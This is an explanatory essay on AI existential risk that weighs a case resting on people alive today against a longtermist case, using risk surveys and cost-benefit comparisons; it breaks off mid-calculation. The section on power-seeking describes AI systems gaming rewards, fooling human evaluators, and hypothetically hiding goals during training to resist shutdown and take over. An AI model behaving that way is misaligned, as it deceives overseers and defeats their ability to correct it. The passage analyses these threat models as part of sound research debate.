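# AI risk and longtermism: whether the case should rest on the danger to people alive today or on the far future

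## What do existential risk and longtermism mean, and what is the shift?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone on Earth or permanently take control of the world away from people. The *present-people case* for reducing this risk counts only the interests of people alive now, nearly all of whom would be victims of such a catastrophe. The *far-future case* counts the value of the generations that could follow, since humanity might otherwise last for a very long time. Philosophers have mostly built the far-future case around two terms, existential risk and longtermism, whose meanings have changed often enough to cause confusion.

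### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk, the simplest term, is the chance that all humans die. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an AI example that later writers have repeated in many forms. People ask a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The programmers had mistakenly let a subgoal, such as getting more computing power, become the overriding goal.

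Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. He sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can recover from, while genocide is a local one that its victims cannot. A worldwide recession affects everyone, but humanity recovers, and Bostrom put even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade in the same class. He reserved the word "existential" for global risks from which humanity could not recover, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

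An outcome can meet the second half of that definition without anyone dying. Bostrom's list included a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals, which would leave any surviving humans permanently disempowered. It also included a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, after which the world reflects only their values. This second case is an example of *lock-in*, a state in which particular values or institutions become permanent or nearly so.

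Later definitions kept this structure. By 2013 Bostrom was writing of "premature" extinction and of the potential for "desirable future development". *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, by Convergence Analysis, compares this wording with later versions. Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition includes "premature" because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His three kinds are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

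Global catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Writers disagree about how large. According to Seth Baum's 2009 review, *Global Catastrophic Risks* sets the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *The Precipice* (2020), Ord mentioned another threshold, a tenth of everyone alive, which today would be about 800 million people. The Black Death may have killed that share of the world's population, but the 1918 influenza killed only a few percent. For AI, the usual examples are attacks by people using AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, list large-scale terrorism and state warfare among the catastrophic harms that AI could enable.

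The terms overlap unevenly:

| What happens | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity; civilisation recovers | No | No | Yes |
| An AI system kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take control for good and leave humans alive but powerless | No | Usually yes | Only if the takeover kills many people |
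| A small group uses AI to fix its own bad values on the world for good | No | Yes | Only if the group kills many people |

The "usually" in the third row allows for cases where another kind of being replaces humans. Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" to include successors to *Homo sapiens*, even digital ones. Greaves accepts that replacing humans as the dominant species, even with AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements were intelligent and sentient. People alive at the time would probably see it differently. Human disempowerment is plainly bad on the present-people case, but on the far-future case, how bad it is depends largely on who or what comes next.

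American law defines the terms differently again. The definitions Congress adopted in December 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limit existential risk to "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk covers anything that would seriously set back civilisation worldwide. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship that killed few people would therefore be a global catastrophic risk under US law, although Oxford philosophers would call it an existential risk.

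### How much loss counts as existential

"Drastically" and "potential" are vague words, and Greaves tries to make them exact. Her proposal relies on *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C happens] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X happens])

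where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but finds 50% reasonable too.

As an invented example, suppose the future has an expected value of 100, or 0 if humanity dies out now. A dictatorship armed with powerful AI then seizes the world. There is a 95% chance that it lasts forever, leaving a future worth 10, and a 5% chance that it falls, making the future worth 100 again. The expected value is now 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, a loss of 85.5%. This is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but falls just short if α is 90%.

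Greaves reads the "if" causally. Suppose the dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. On her reading, the catastrophe happens when the dictators take over. Learning the truth later is terrible news for the public, but it is not the catastrophe, because it does not make the regime any harder to remove.

The formula has no separate term for the people who die. Their deaths lower V like any other loss, but they make up very little of the total if the future is large. Greaves likewise says that when people classify extinction or a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, they are thinking mainly of its effects across the whole of the future. So the concept of existential risk already relies on long-term thinking. Anyone who proposes to drop the philosophy about future generations and "just talk about existential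 risk" has kept most of that philosophy, unless they use the term to mean extinction, as Congress did.

The concept also depends on a moral assumption. It measures other losses against premature extinction, and Greaves concedes that this works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some ethical views deny. Bostrom ran into a related problem in 2002, which he left unsolved. Many people now alive hope to live to see a much better world. If a "desirable" future has to include them, even a smooth transition to that world eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then without a breakthrough in extending life.

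### Longtermism

*Longtermism* is the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority of our time. *Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 and at first used it in something close to the strong sense. He later used it for the weaker claim, partly because far more people find that claim attractive.

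Greaves and MacAskill also developed a more technical form of the strong view. It says, roughly, that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is always among the few with the best expected effects on the very long run. In practice, one could first compare options only by their effects after, say, a thousand years, then use the nearer effects to choose among the leading ones. The weaker view does not make this claim, and it is compatible with thinking that poverty or disease is just as urgent. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use "longtermism" in roughly this weaker sense in *Essays on Longtermism*.

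Neither version mentions catastrophe. A longtermist might decide that the best way to help future people is to speed up economic growth, or to reform political institutions before they become difficult to change. And someone with no interest in the far future can work full time on preventing extinction, if they think extinction is likely enough to happen soon.

### Near risks and far-off value

The "long-term" in longtermism suggests a worry about distant dangers, which causes a good deal of needless argument. When a catastrophe might happen is a separate question from when most of the value it would destroy would have existed.

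An AI system that kills everyone in 2040 is a near-term risk by anyone's standard. In the same interview, Ord noted that a typical species lasts about a million years and that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which would leave some 800,000 years. A young person today might hope to see seventy of them. Over 99.99% of the time lost in the catastrophe would have come after everyone now living had died. The risk is equally near whether someone cares about the seventy years, the 800,000, or both.

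There are also distant risks. Bostrom described a future in which, over a very long period, competition wears away the things people value, though he thought that choices made fairly soon might decide whether this happens.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias missed part of this distinction in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). He pointed out that self-described longtermists were claiming a significant chance of human extinction from AI within 20 to 40 years, and that people don't need an unusual philosophy to want to prevent that. He was right about the timing of the danger. But better forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't determine how much weight future people should get, and that weight may still affect how much society should give up to reduce the risk.

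### From 2002 to 2025

In the written record, concern for the far future mostly came before the case for fearing AI for our own sake. Bostrom argued in 2002 that existential risks already threatened everybody, and that counting future generations multiplied the harm by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he put the far future at the centre. He argued that a utilitarian who counts every life that could exist should put reducing existential risk before everything else.

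The same paper considers a utilitarian who counts only the people who exist or will come to exist anyway. If none of today's people will live to enjoy an advanced civilisation, this utilitarian should rank extinction alongside poverty, hunger and disease as a very important concern, but not one that overrides the others. If some of them might, there is also a reason to speed up technology. So by 2003 both the case based on people alive today and the case based on the far future had been raised, as had the possibility that they support different actions.

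For years the people who acted on these ideas had no better label than "people interested in x-risk reduction". Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. MacAskill's word "longtermism" caught on there after 2017. Ord's 2020 book drew on both cases. In the interview, he called the reasons "rooted in the present" the most obvious, but said the long-term future moved him most.

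Longtermism became widely known in 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* and large funds had "future" in their names. Critics responded the same year, including Yglesias and the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that the prospect of dying soon persuades people without any of the philosophy. People began talking about near-term extinction again, and some organisations changed their wording too.

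In 2025 attention moved again, this time towards the quality of the futures in which humanity survives, above all with MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since the idea was older. MacAskill had warned in a 2022 reply to Alexander that people might succeed in making AI safe and then use it to lock in highly suboptimal values, and he attributed a large share of the future's expected loss to this. Bostrom's 2002 list already covered such an outcome.

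### Two shifts

Two separate changes of mind are easy to confuse. The *shift of reason* is the move from worrying about AI because of the danger to people alive today to worrying about it because of the far future. The *shift of aim* is the move from preventing catastrophe to improving the futures in which humanity survives.

Shifting the case for reducing AI risk from people alive today to the far future requires a moral premise, that the lives of people who do not yet exist give us strong reasons to act now. It also requires an empirical premise, that what we do about AI has lasting effects that we can foresee at least roughly. Someone can accept both premises and continue doing the same work, because preventing extinction protects both present and future people.

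The shift of aim needs three further premises: surviving futures must differ greatly in value, people today must be able to influence which one comes about, and effort put into influencing this must do more good than the same effort put into survival. None of these follows from caring about future generations, so a committed longtermist could reject all three and work only on preventing extinction.

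A large shift of aim is hard to defend without at least some of the shift of reason. People alive now have their own reasons to avoid an AI-backed dictatorship, since they would have to live under it, but most of the benefit of a better long-term future would go to people born much later.

The border between the two aims also depends on the definitions. Stopping a permanent tyranny counts as preventing an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but as improving a surviving future under Congress's, because humans would be alive either way. Under Greaves's formula, the classification depends partly on α. On the invented scale from 0 to 100, work that raises a surviving future from 60 to 70 prevents no existential catastrophe under either threshold. Such work is the clearest departure from the older programme of reducing existential risk.

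## Is the danger to people alive today enough?

If the danger to people alive today already justifies all the work on AI risk that anyone wants to do, it makes little practical difference whether the case rests on that danger or on the far future. Several writers think this is roughly true. They are probably right about government policy, but their case is weaker when AI safety has to compete for money with the most effective charities.

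### "You and everyone you know"

Alexander's 2022 post started from forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, including a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, might therefore kill anyone now under about fifty, or in Alexander's words "you and everyone you know". He also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful people who plan only for the next hundred years will rarely disagree about what to do.

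He allowed some exceptions. Longtermists might fund projects that raise economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, because the gains compound over centuries. They might also fund efforts to change society's values slowly. In practice, he rarely saw them do either.

Alexander also invented a case where longtermists and people who count only those alive today would judge differently. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only present people has no reason to prefer one to the other. A longtermist would prevent the war, because it would also stop all future generations from existing. But Alexander admitted that he had made the rescue from poverty certain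 only so that the sums would work, and that nobody ever gets such an offer.

He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, and that a good global health charity would need about $30 million to save that many people. He thought that spending $30 million on preventing the apocalypse would probably buy much more than a one-in-a-million chance of success. This is an empirical guess, not a moral one, and the convergence claim largely depends on it.

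A few months earlier, Neel Nanda had made much the same case to effective altruists in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). Nanda works on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He argued that most of what the movement does about extinction is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He doesn't call himself a longtermist, and he gives people in the distant future much less weight than people alive now, but he thought this made almost no difference to what he should work on. He also thought people don't need a theory of expected value to take small chances of disaster seriously, since everyone already wants bridges and planes to fail far less than 0.1% of the time.

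Some readers of Nanda's post were not satisfied. One replied that a large risk isn't enough without a good plan for reducing it, and many people in the field doubt that all AI safety research helps. Someone who campaigns against factory farming can accept everything Nanda wrote about extinction and keep campaigning. Nanda had conceded that a reasonable person might consider factory farming or global poverty an even bigger problem. This is a large concession, because it means the danger to people alive today makes AI risk important, but perhaps not more important than everything else.

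### Current estimates

People who give a probability of AI catastrophe are often answering different questions, which accounts for some of the spread in their answers.

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers in the survey gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median was 10%, and their answers agreed much more closely than the researchers' did, but Kauk suspects that the models mostly repeat an average of what people have written, so their answers add little to the evidence.

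The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
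|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster on this scale is a global catastrophe that humanity could survive, so the same experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability.

In an earlier tournament, which the institute ran in 2022 and Hadshar helped to write up, the specialists gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance. The superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, gave it a 2.13% chance. Some other alarming figures are about much smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. For that panel, losses of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

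Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Paul Christiano at 46%. The list mixes definitions too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears on it at 10–25%, but his estimate, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more specific personal estimate of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

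In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objected that Hubinger's figure has no data behind it and only sounds scientific. She is right that there are no past AI extinctions to count. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley address the same difficulty in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They argue that near misses and technological trends still provide some evidence, and that to make a decision we often need to know only whether the risk is above some low value, which varies with the decision.

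### The test governments already use

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, the standard way for US agencies to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They think longtermist arguments would demand more sacrifice than voters would accept.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" sets a very high threshold for a global catastrophe, at least 5 billion deaths. It uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

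Next they list measures against all three dangers, from vaccine prototypes to AI safety research, and estimate that the package would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would cut the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that each fit what we know about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds.

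To turn lives into dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, which agencies infer from how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. The lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses is $7 million. With 330 million Americans, and at least five people in nine dying in a catastrophe, the calculation is:

- 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 American lives saved in expectation (they round down slightly)
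- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if the government paid everything now and gained nothing until the end of the decade. The benefit still exceeds $400 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, and with a less pessimistic value of life and discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

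This is a strong argument for the package, but most of the package has nothing to do with AI. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics, including a national system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. They also argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they only prevented outbreaks about as bad as COVID-19. AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion". So the package could pass the test even if its AI component achieved nothing.

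The AI component has to pass a cost-benefit test on its own, and a very small reduction in risk would be enough. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then a cut of about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000 of averting a catastrophe, would justify spending $10 billion. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would only have to remove about one part in 700 of the decade's AI risk. If the risk is instead just 0.08%, the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for slow progress up to 2030, the money would have to remove about 2% of it, or more if the catastrophe killed fewer than 5 billion people.

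It seems very likely that $10 billion of competent research and regulation could achieve this. A more serious doubt is whether the work would reduce the risk at all. Safety research might make AI systems more useful and so speed up a dangerous race between companies. If so, it could increase the risk overall and miss even a low target for reducing it. Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate how much the AI spending would achieve.

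### Against the best charities

A project that passes a cost-benefit test is better than much ordinary public spending, but it may not be the best way to help people. In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was sceptical of the convergence claim, compared AI safety with other causes donors could fund, counting only the lives of people alive today.

He took an old estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. The estimate didn't make clear whether this meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point, and he chose the first. He then assumed thirty years of spending, Ord's total risk of 10%, and 8 billion people who would otherwise die:

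$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.10) = $375 per life

Using similarly rough methods, he estimated that preventing biological catastrophes would cost $1,000 per life saved, and preventing nuclear war $1,250. Global health charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets, cost about $4,500 per life saved. Campaigns for farmed animals came to about $450 for the equivalent of one human life.

AI narrowly comes first among these specific causes, but Lifland concluded that they were all "approximately" equal because most of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The $375 multiplies a few guesses together, whereas the charity evaluator GiveWell had spent years on estimates like the $4,500. Lifland also counted all 8 billion people now alive as potential victims, which makes AI look better than a stricter count would, because many of them will die of other causes before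 a catastrophe later this century.

Lifland's figure also depends directly on the probability of catastrophe. If spending always removes the same fraction of the risk, then halving the risk doubles the cost of saving a life:

| Total AI risk | Cost per present life | Cheaper than global health ($4,500)? | Cheaper than animal welfare ($450)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $375 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
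| 5% | $750 | Yes | No |
| 2% | $1,875 | Yes | No |
| 0.8% | About $4,700 | About equal | No |
| 0.1% | $37,500 | No | No |

Saving a life by reducing AI risk costs more than saving one through global health if the total risk is below roughly 0.8%. Nanda's threshold of 1% is only just above that. At 1%, reducing AI risk costs $3,750 per life saved, so with these numbers a person who accepts his minimum claim has almost no reason to move money from malaria to AI. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, it costs a sixth as much per life as global health, but Lifland's estimates could be off by more than a factor of six.

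Animal welfare looks like a stronger competitor, since it comes out ahead of AI at any risk below about 8%. But the comparison depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts, and many people would give it far less weight than Lifland's source did, while some would give it more. Farmed chickens also live for between 40 days and two years, so most of the birds that benefit from a reform don't exist when a donor pays for the campaign. Someone who counts only beings alive today therefore can't consistently count all of the reform's benefits.

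Thornley has himself accepted that spending on global health may save more present lives for the same money. In an online debate, he said that the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations implied about $9,000 per present life, and that spending the same amount on malaria prevention would save about two people. Another participant thought this was clearly wrong, arguing that if a new Manhattan Project for AI safety cost $26 billion and cut the risk by just one percentage point, it would save present lives at $325 each. Thornley replied that all such figures are necessarily somewhat vague, because there is little evidence on how much any project reduces the risk. The two figures also cover different spending. His $9,000 is an average over a package that consists mostly of pandemic measures, so it may be far too high for AI, or too low.

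The strongest objection to Lifland's estimate of $375 per life is that it may apply only to the first money spent. One commenter on his post guessed that the first $1 billion for existential risk would do a great deal of good, but expected donors and governments to spend tens of billions over the following decades. By then, an extra donation might achieve 10 to 100 times less. A tenfold drop would raise the cost per life to $3,750, about the same as in global health, and a hundredfold drop would raise it to $37,500. Lifland found this plausible but not obvious, because he thought AI safety was such a young field that there might not have been any easy early successes to use up. The objection is stronger now than in 2022, because many more people work on AI safety than when 80,000 Hours made its estimate.

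Both tests can be applied to the same $10 billion. Given to global health charities at $4,500 a life, it would save about 2.2 million people. To match that, AI spending would need to cut the risk of a catastrophe with 5 billion deaths by about 0.044 percentage points, even with no discount for delay. That is nearly thirty times the cut that satisfies the government test. Even the lowest official American value for a life is more than 1,500 times what a charity needs to save someone in a poor country. Counting victims in every country and leaving out the discount closes most of that 1,500-fold gap, but not all of it.

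### Would AI systems seek power?

All these calculations take the probability of catastrophe as an input. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions one of the main arguments that this probability is high.

In Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, companies will soon be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely seem to have them. Some of the faulty agents will seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity altogether. Much of this relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it.

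Thorstad replies that useful things are not always worth pursuing by any means necessary. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power could likewise be useful to an AI agent that still wouldn't disempower humanity to get it. Anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful has to show that many agents would go that far.

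Defenders of the argument point to AI systems that have learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks we can't learn much about advanced AI from systems this simple. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

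He also examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which carries some reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while a room might contain several states to move between. Across all the ways of arranging these rewards among the states, the highest reward falls in the room more often than on shutdown, because the room has more states. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown.

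To show what is wrong with this argument, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than any room, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If we can learn nothing about real AI systems from that, we can't learn much about shutdown from the original result either. Counting shuffled rewards also leaves out how training shapes an agent's values. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would lead them to harm an old woman instead of helping her across the road, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly became a criminal.

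This is a good criticism of the theorem. The best reply drops the theorem and appeals to how developers train AI, as Shulman and Thornley do in their short sketch of the danger. Developers reward the behaviour they can measure, and AI systems keep finding unintended ways to earn the reward. One paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another used a camera trick to convince human evaluators that a robot hand was completing its task. Such failures have had few consequences so far because people could switch the system off or change its rewards. But a more capable system might infer that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. It would then have a reason to behave well during training and hide its goal until it could defeat any human response, perhaps together with other AI systems.

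If that is possible, GPT-4o's answer about cancer is weak evidence of safety, since a system that hid its goals would give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to say so. A model can also understand morality without being motivated by it. But the sketch describes something that could happen and doesn't establish that it is likely. Its examples of deception come from narrow systems and fall far short of a plan to take over the world.

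Thorstad doesn't give a probability of his own. He concludes only that the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. If he persuaded someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 0.5%, saving a life through AI safety would cost $7,500 on Lifland's assumptions, and global health would be the better choice. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the $10 billion would have to remove about 3% of the decade's AI risk to break even, which still seems achievable. So his paper could change where a donor gives without changing what a government should do. He similarly concludes that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

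### Why low probabilities matter more for present people

A lower estimate of AI risk reduces the benefit of safety work by the same proportion whether we count only people alive today or every generation to come. If the risk is a tenth of what people believed, the same work saves a tenth as many lives. The present-people case can't count more than about 8 billion lives, so it soon falls behind other good causes as the risk estimate falls. The far-future case may count so many more lives that it could lose 90% or even 99% of its value and still be stronger than the case for those causes.

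Suppose someone counts a hundred future lives for every present one. With Lifland's other assumptions, work on AI risk would beat work on global health at any risk above about 0.008%, instead of 0.8%. At a risk of 0.1%, it would be an excellent investment for this person but a poor one for someone who counts only people alive today. A commenter on Alexander's post made the same point, adding that the arguments for a high probability tend to be brittle and that it is fairly easy to construct others for a low one. A longtermist has less need to settle whether the probability is high or low, but has to defend claims about the size and value of the future.

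William MacAskill raised a practical version of this worry in the same discussion. Even if longtermists and others agreed in 2022 on what to do, he said, this was "a very fragile state of affairs" that new evidence or more money could easily upset. If AI progress slowed and the danger no longer seemed close, people who had joined only because they feared for their own lives might leave for other work.

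At the lowest risk estimates, the AI spending fails even the government test. If LeCun's figure of under 0.01% covers a century and the risk is constant, the risk per decade is below 0.001%. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the spending must reduce the risk by 0.0015 percentage points to break even, so even eliminating the entire risk would not be worth $10 billion.

### What else the money could buy

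The danger to people alive today is enough to justify a government choosing AI safety over the next road or pollution rule. This holds at the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, and at the 2% by 2100 that experts expect if progress is slow. To disagree, a sceptic would have to give a probability close to LeCun's, or think that the programme would be useless or harmful. Selfish voters also have a reason to support the spending, because the state can share the cost among millions of people. But a selfish person has hardly any reason to donate, since one private gift barely changes the donor's own chance of survival.

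For someone who wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed sum, the danger to people alive today may not be enough to make the case. AI safety could be ten times better than malaria prevention or ten times worse, depending mainly on how much the next dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The answer may also be different for a talented researcher, whose work could help the field far more than their money would. Most people who ask whether AI risk should come before everything else are either donors or researchers of this kind, and for them the value of future generations could well decide the question.

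Alexander, replying to Lifland, doubted that ordinary people think this way. He wrote that if they had to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages, their answer wouldn't depend on a calculation. But he also said that what longtermism he had came from a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Someone who counts only the people alive today leaves out that extra badness.

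## What does the far future add to the argument?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent anyone else from ever being born. Supporters of the far-future case think that the second loss is by far the larger. Their argument has five premises:

1. If humanity survives, the future could hold a vast number of good lives.
2. It matters morally whether those lives exist and how well they go.
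3. AI could end or ruin that future soon.
4. People alive now can make this less likely.
5. No other use of the same money or effort would do comparable good.

The present-people case also depends on AI being dangerous soon, on people being able to reduce the danger, and on this work doing more good than the alternatives. It doesn't depend on how long humanity could last or how much people who may never be born matter. It also doesn't require AI safety work to prevent a catastrophe permanently. Delaying one by 150 years is as good as preventing it for people alive today, though the delay would save almost none of a very long future.

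The far-future case for preventing extinction assumes that it is bad for future people never to exist, which is more controversial than the claim that harms matter equally whenever they occur. 80,000 Hours illustrates the second claim in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* with the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a forest, where a child later cuts a foot on it. Most people think this is just as bad if the child comes along in a hundred years. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the general principle in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*: the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. But the glass injures a child who exists, whereas after extinction there are no children to injure. Someone can therefore agree about the glass and still deny, as some philosophers do, that it is bad for future people never to exist.

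### How many people there could be

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many people could live at once in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³. He also estimated the number of simulated people. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. By 2013 he was estimating the total number of lives over the whole future. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give his figures as at least 10³² biological lives of a century each, or 10⁵² simulated ones.

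These are estimates of how many people could exist if nearly everything went well. To compare projects, we need the expected number, which averages over the futures in which humanity dies out early. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tried to estimate it, starting from scenarios like these:

| Where people live | How long | Lives per century | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | About 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
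| Solar System | 2.5 billion years | 2 × 10¹⁹ | About 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The figures for Earth are the best supported. The million years is again the lifespan of a typical species, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at about 11 billion. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplied Earth's population by two billion, because the Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as Earth receives. The 2.5 billion years is just the midpoint between one million years and the five billion that the Sun has left in its present phase. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could use so much of a star's energy or would want to.

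Unlikely but enormous futures dominate the expected number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, point out that a 50% chance of having no future at all only halves that number. But if we expected 10 billion people per century for a million years, and then came to think there was a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number would rise a hundredfold.

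Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ future lives as their main estimate, and think the true figure is higher. They also try 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ for readers who give no chance to space settlement or digital people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument reaches 10¹⁴ differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion lives per century. So 10¹⁴ is fairly modest, though still more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

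### One chance in a million

Suppose a project cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million, say from 5% to 4.9999%. Suppose also that the future would otherwise hold 10¹⁶ people, which Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call a typical lower-end estimate. A billion people per century for a billion years would come to that many. Then:

- Present lives saved in expectation: 8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000
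- Future lives saved in expectation: 10¹⁶ ÷ 1 million = 10 billion

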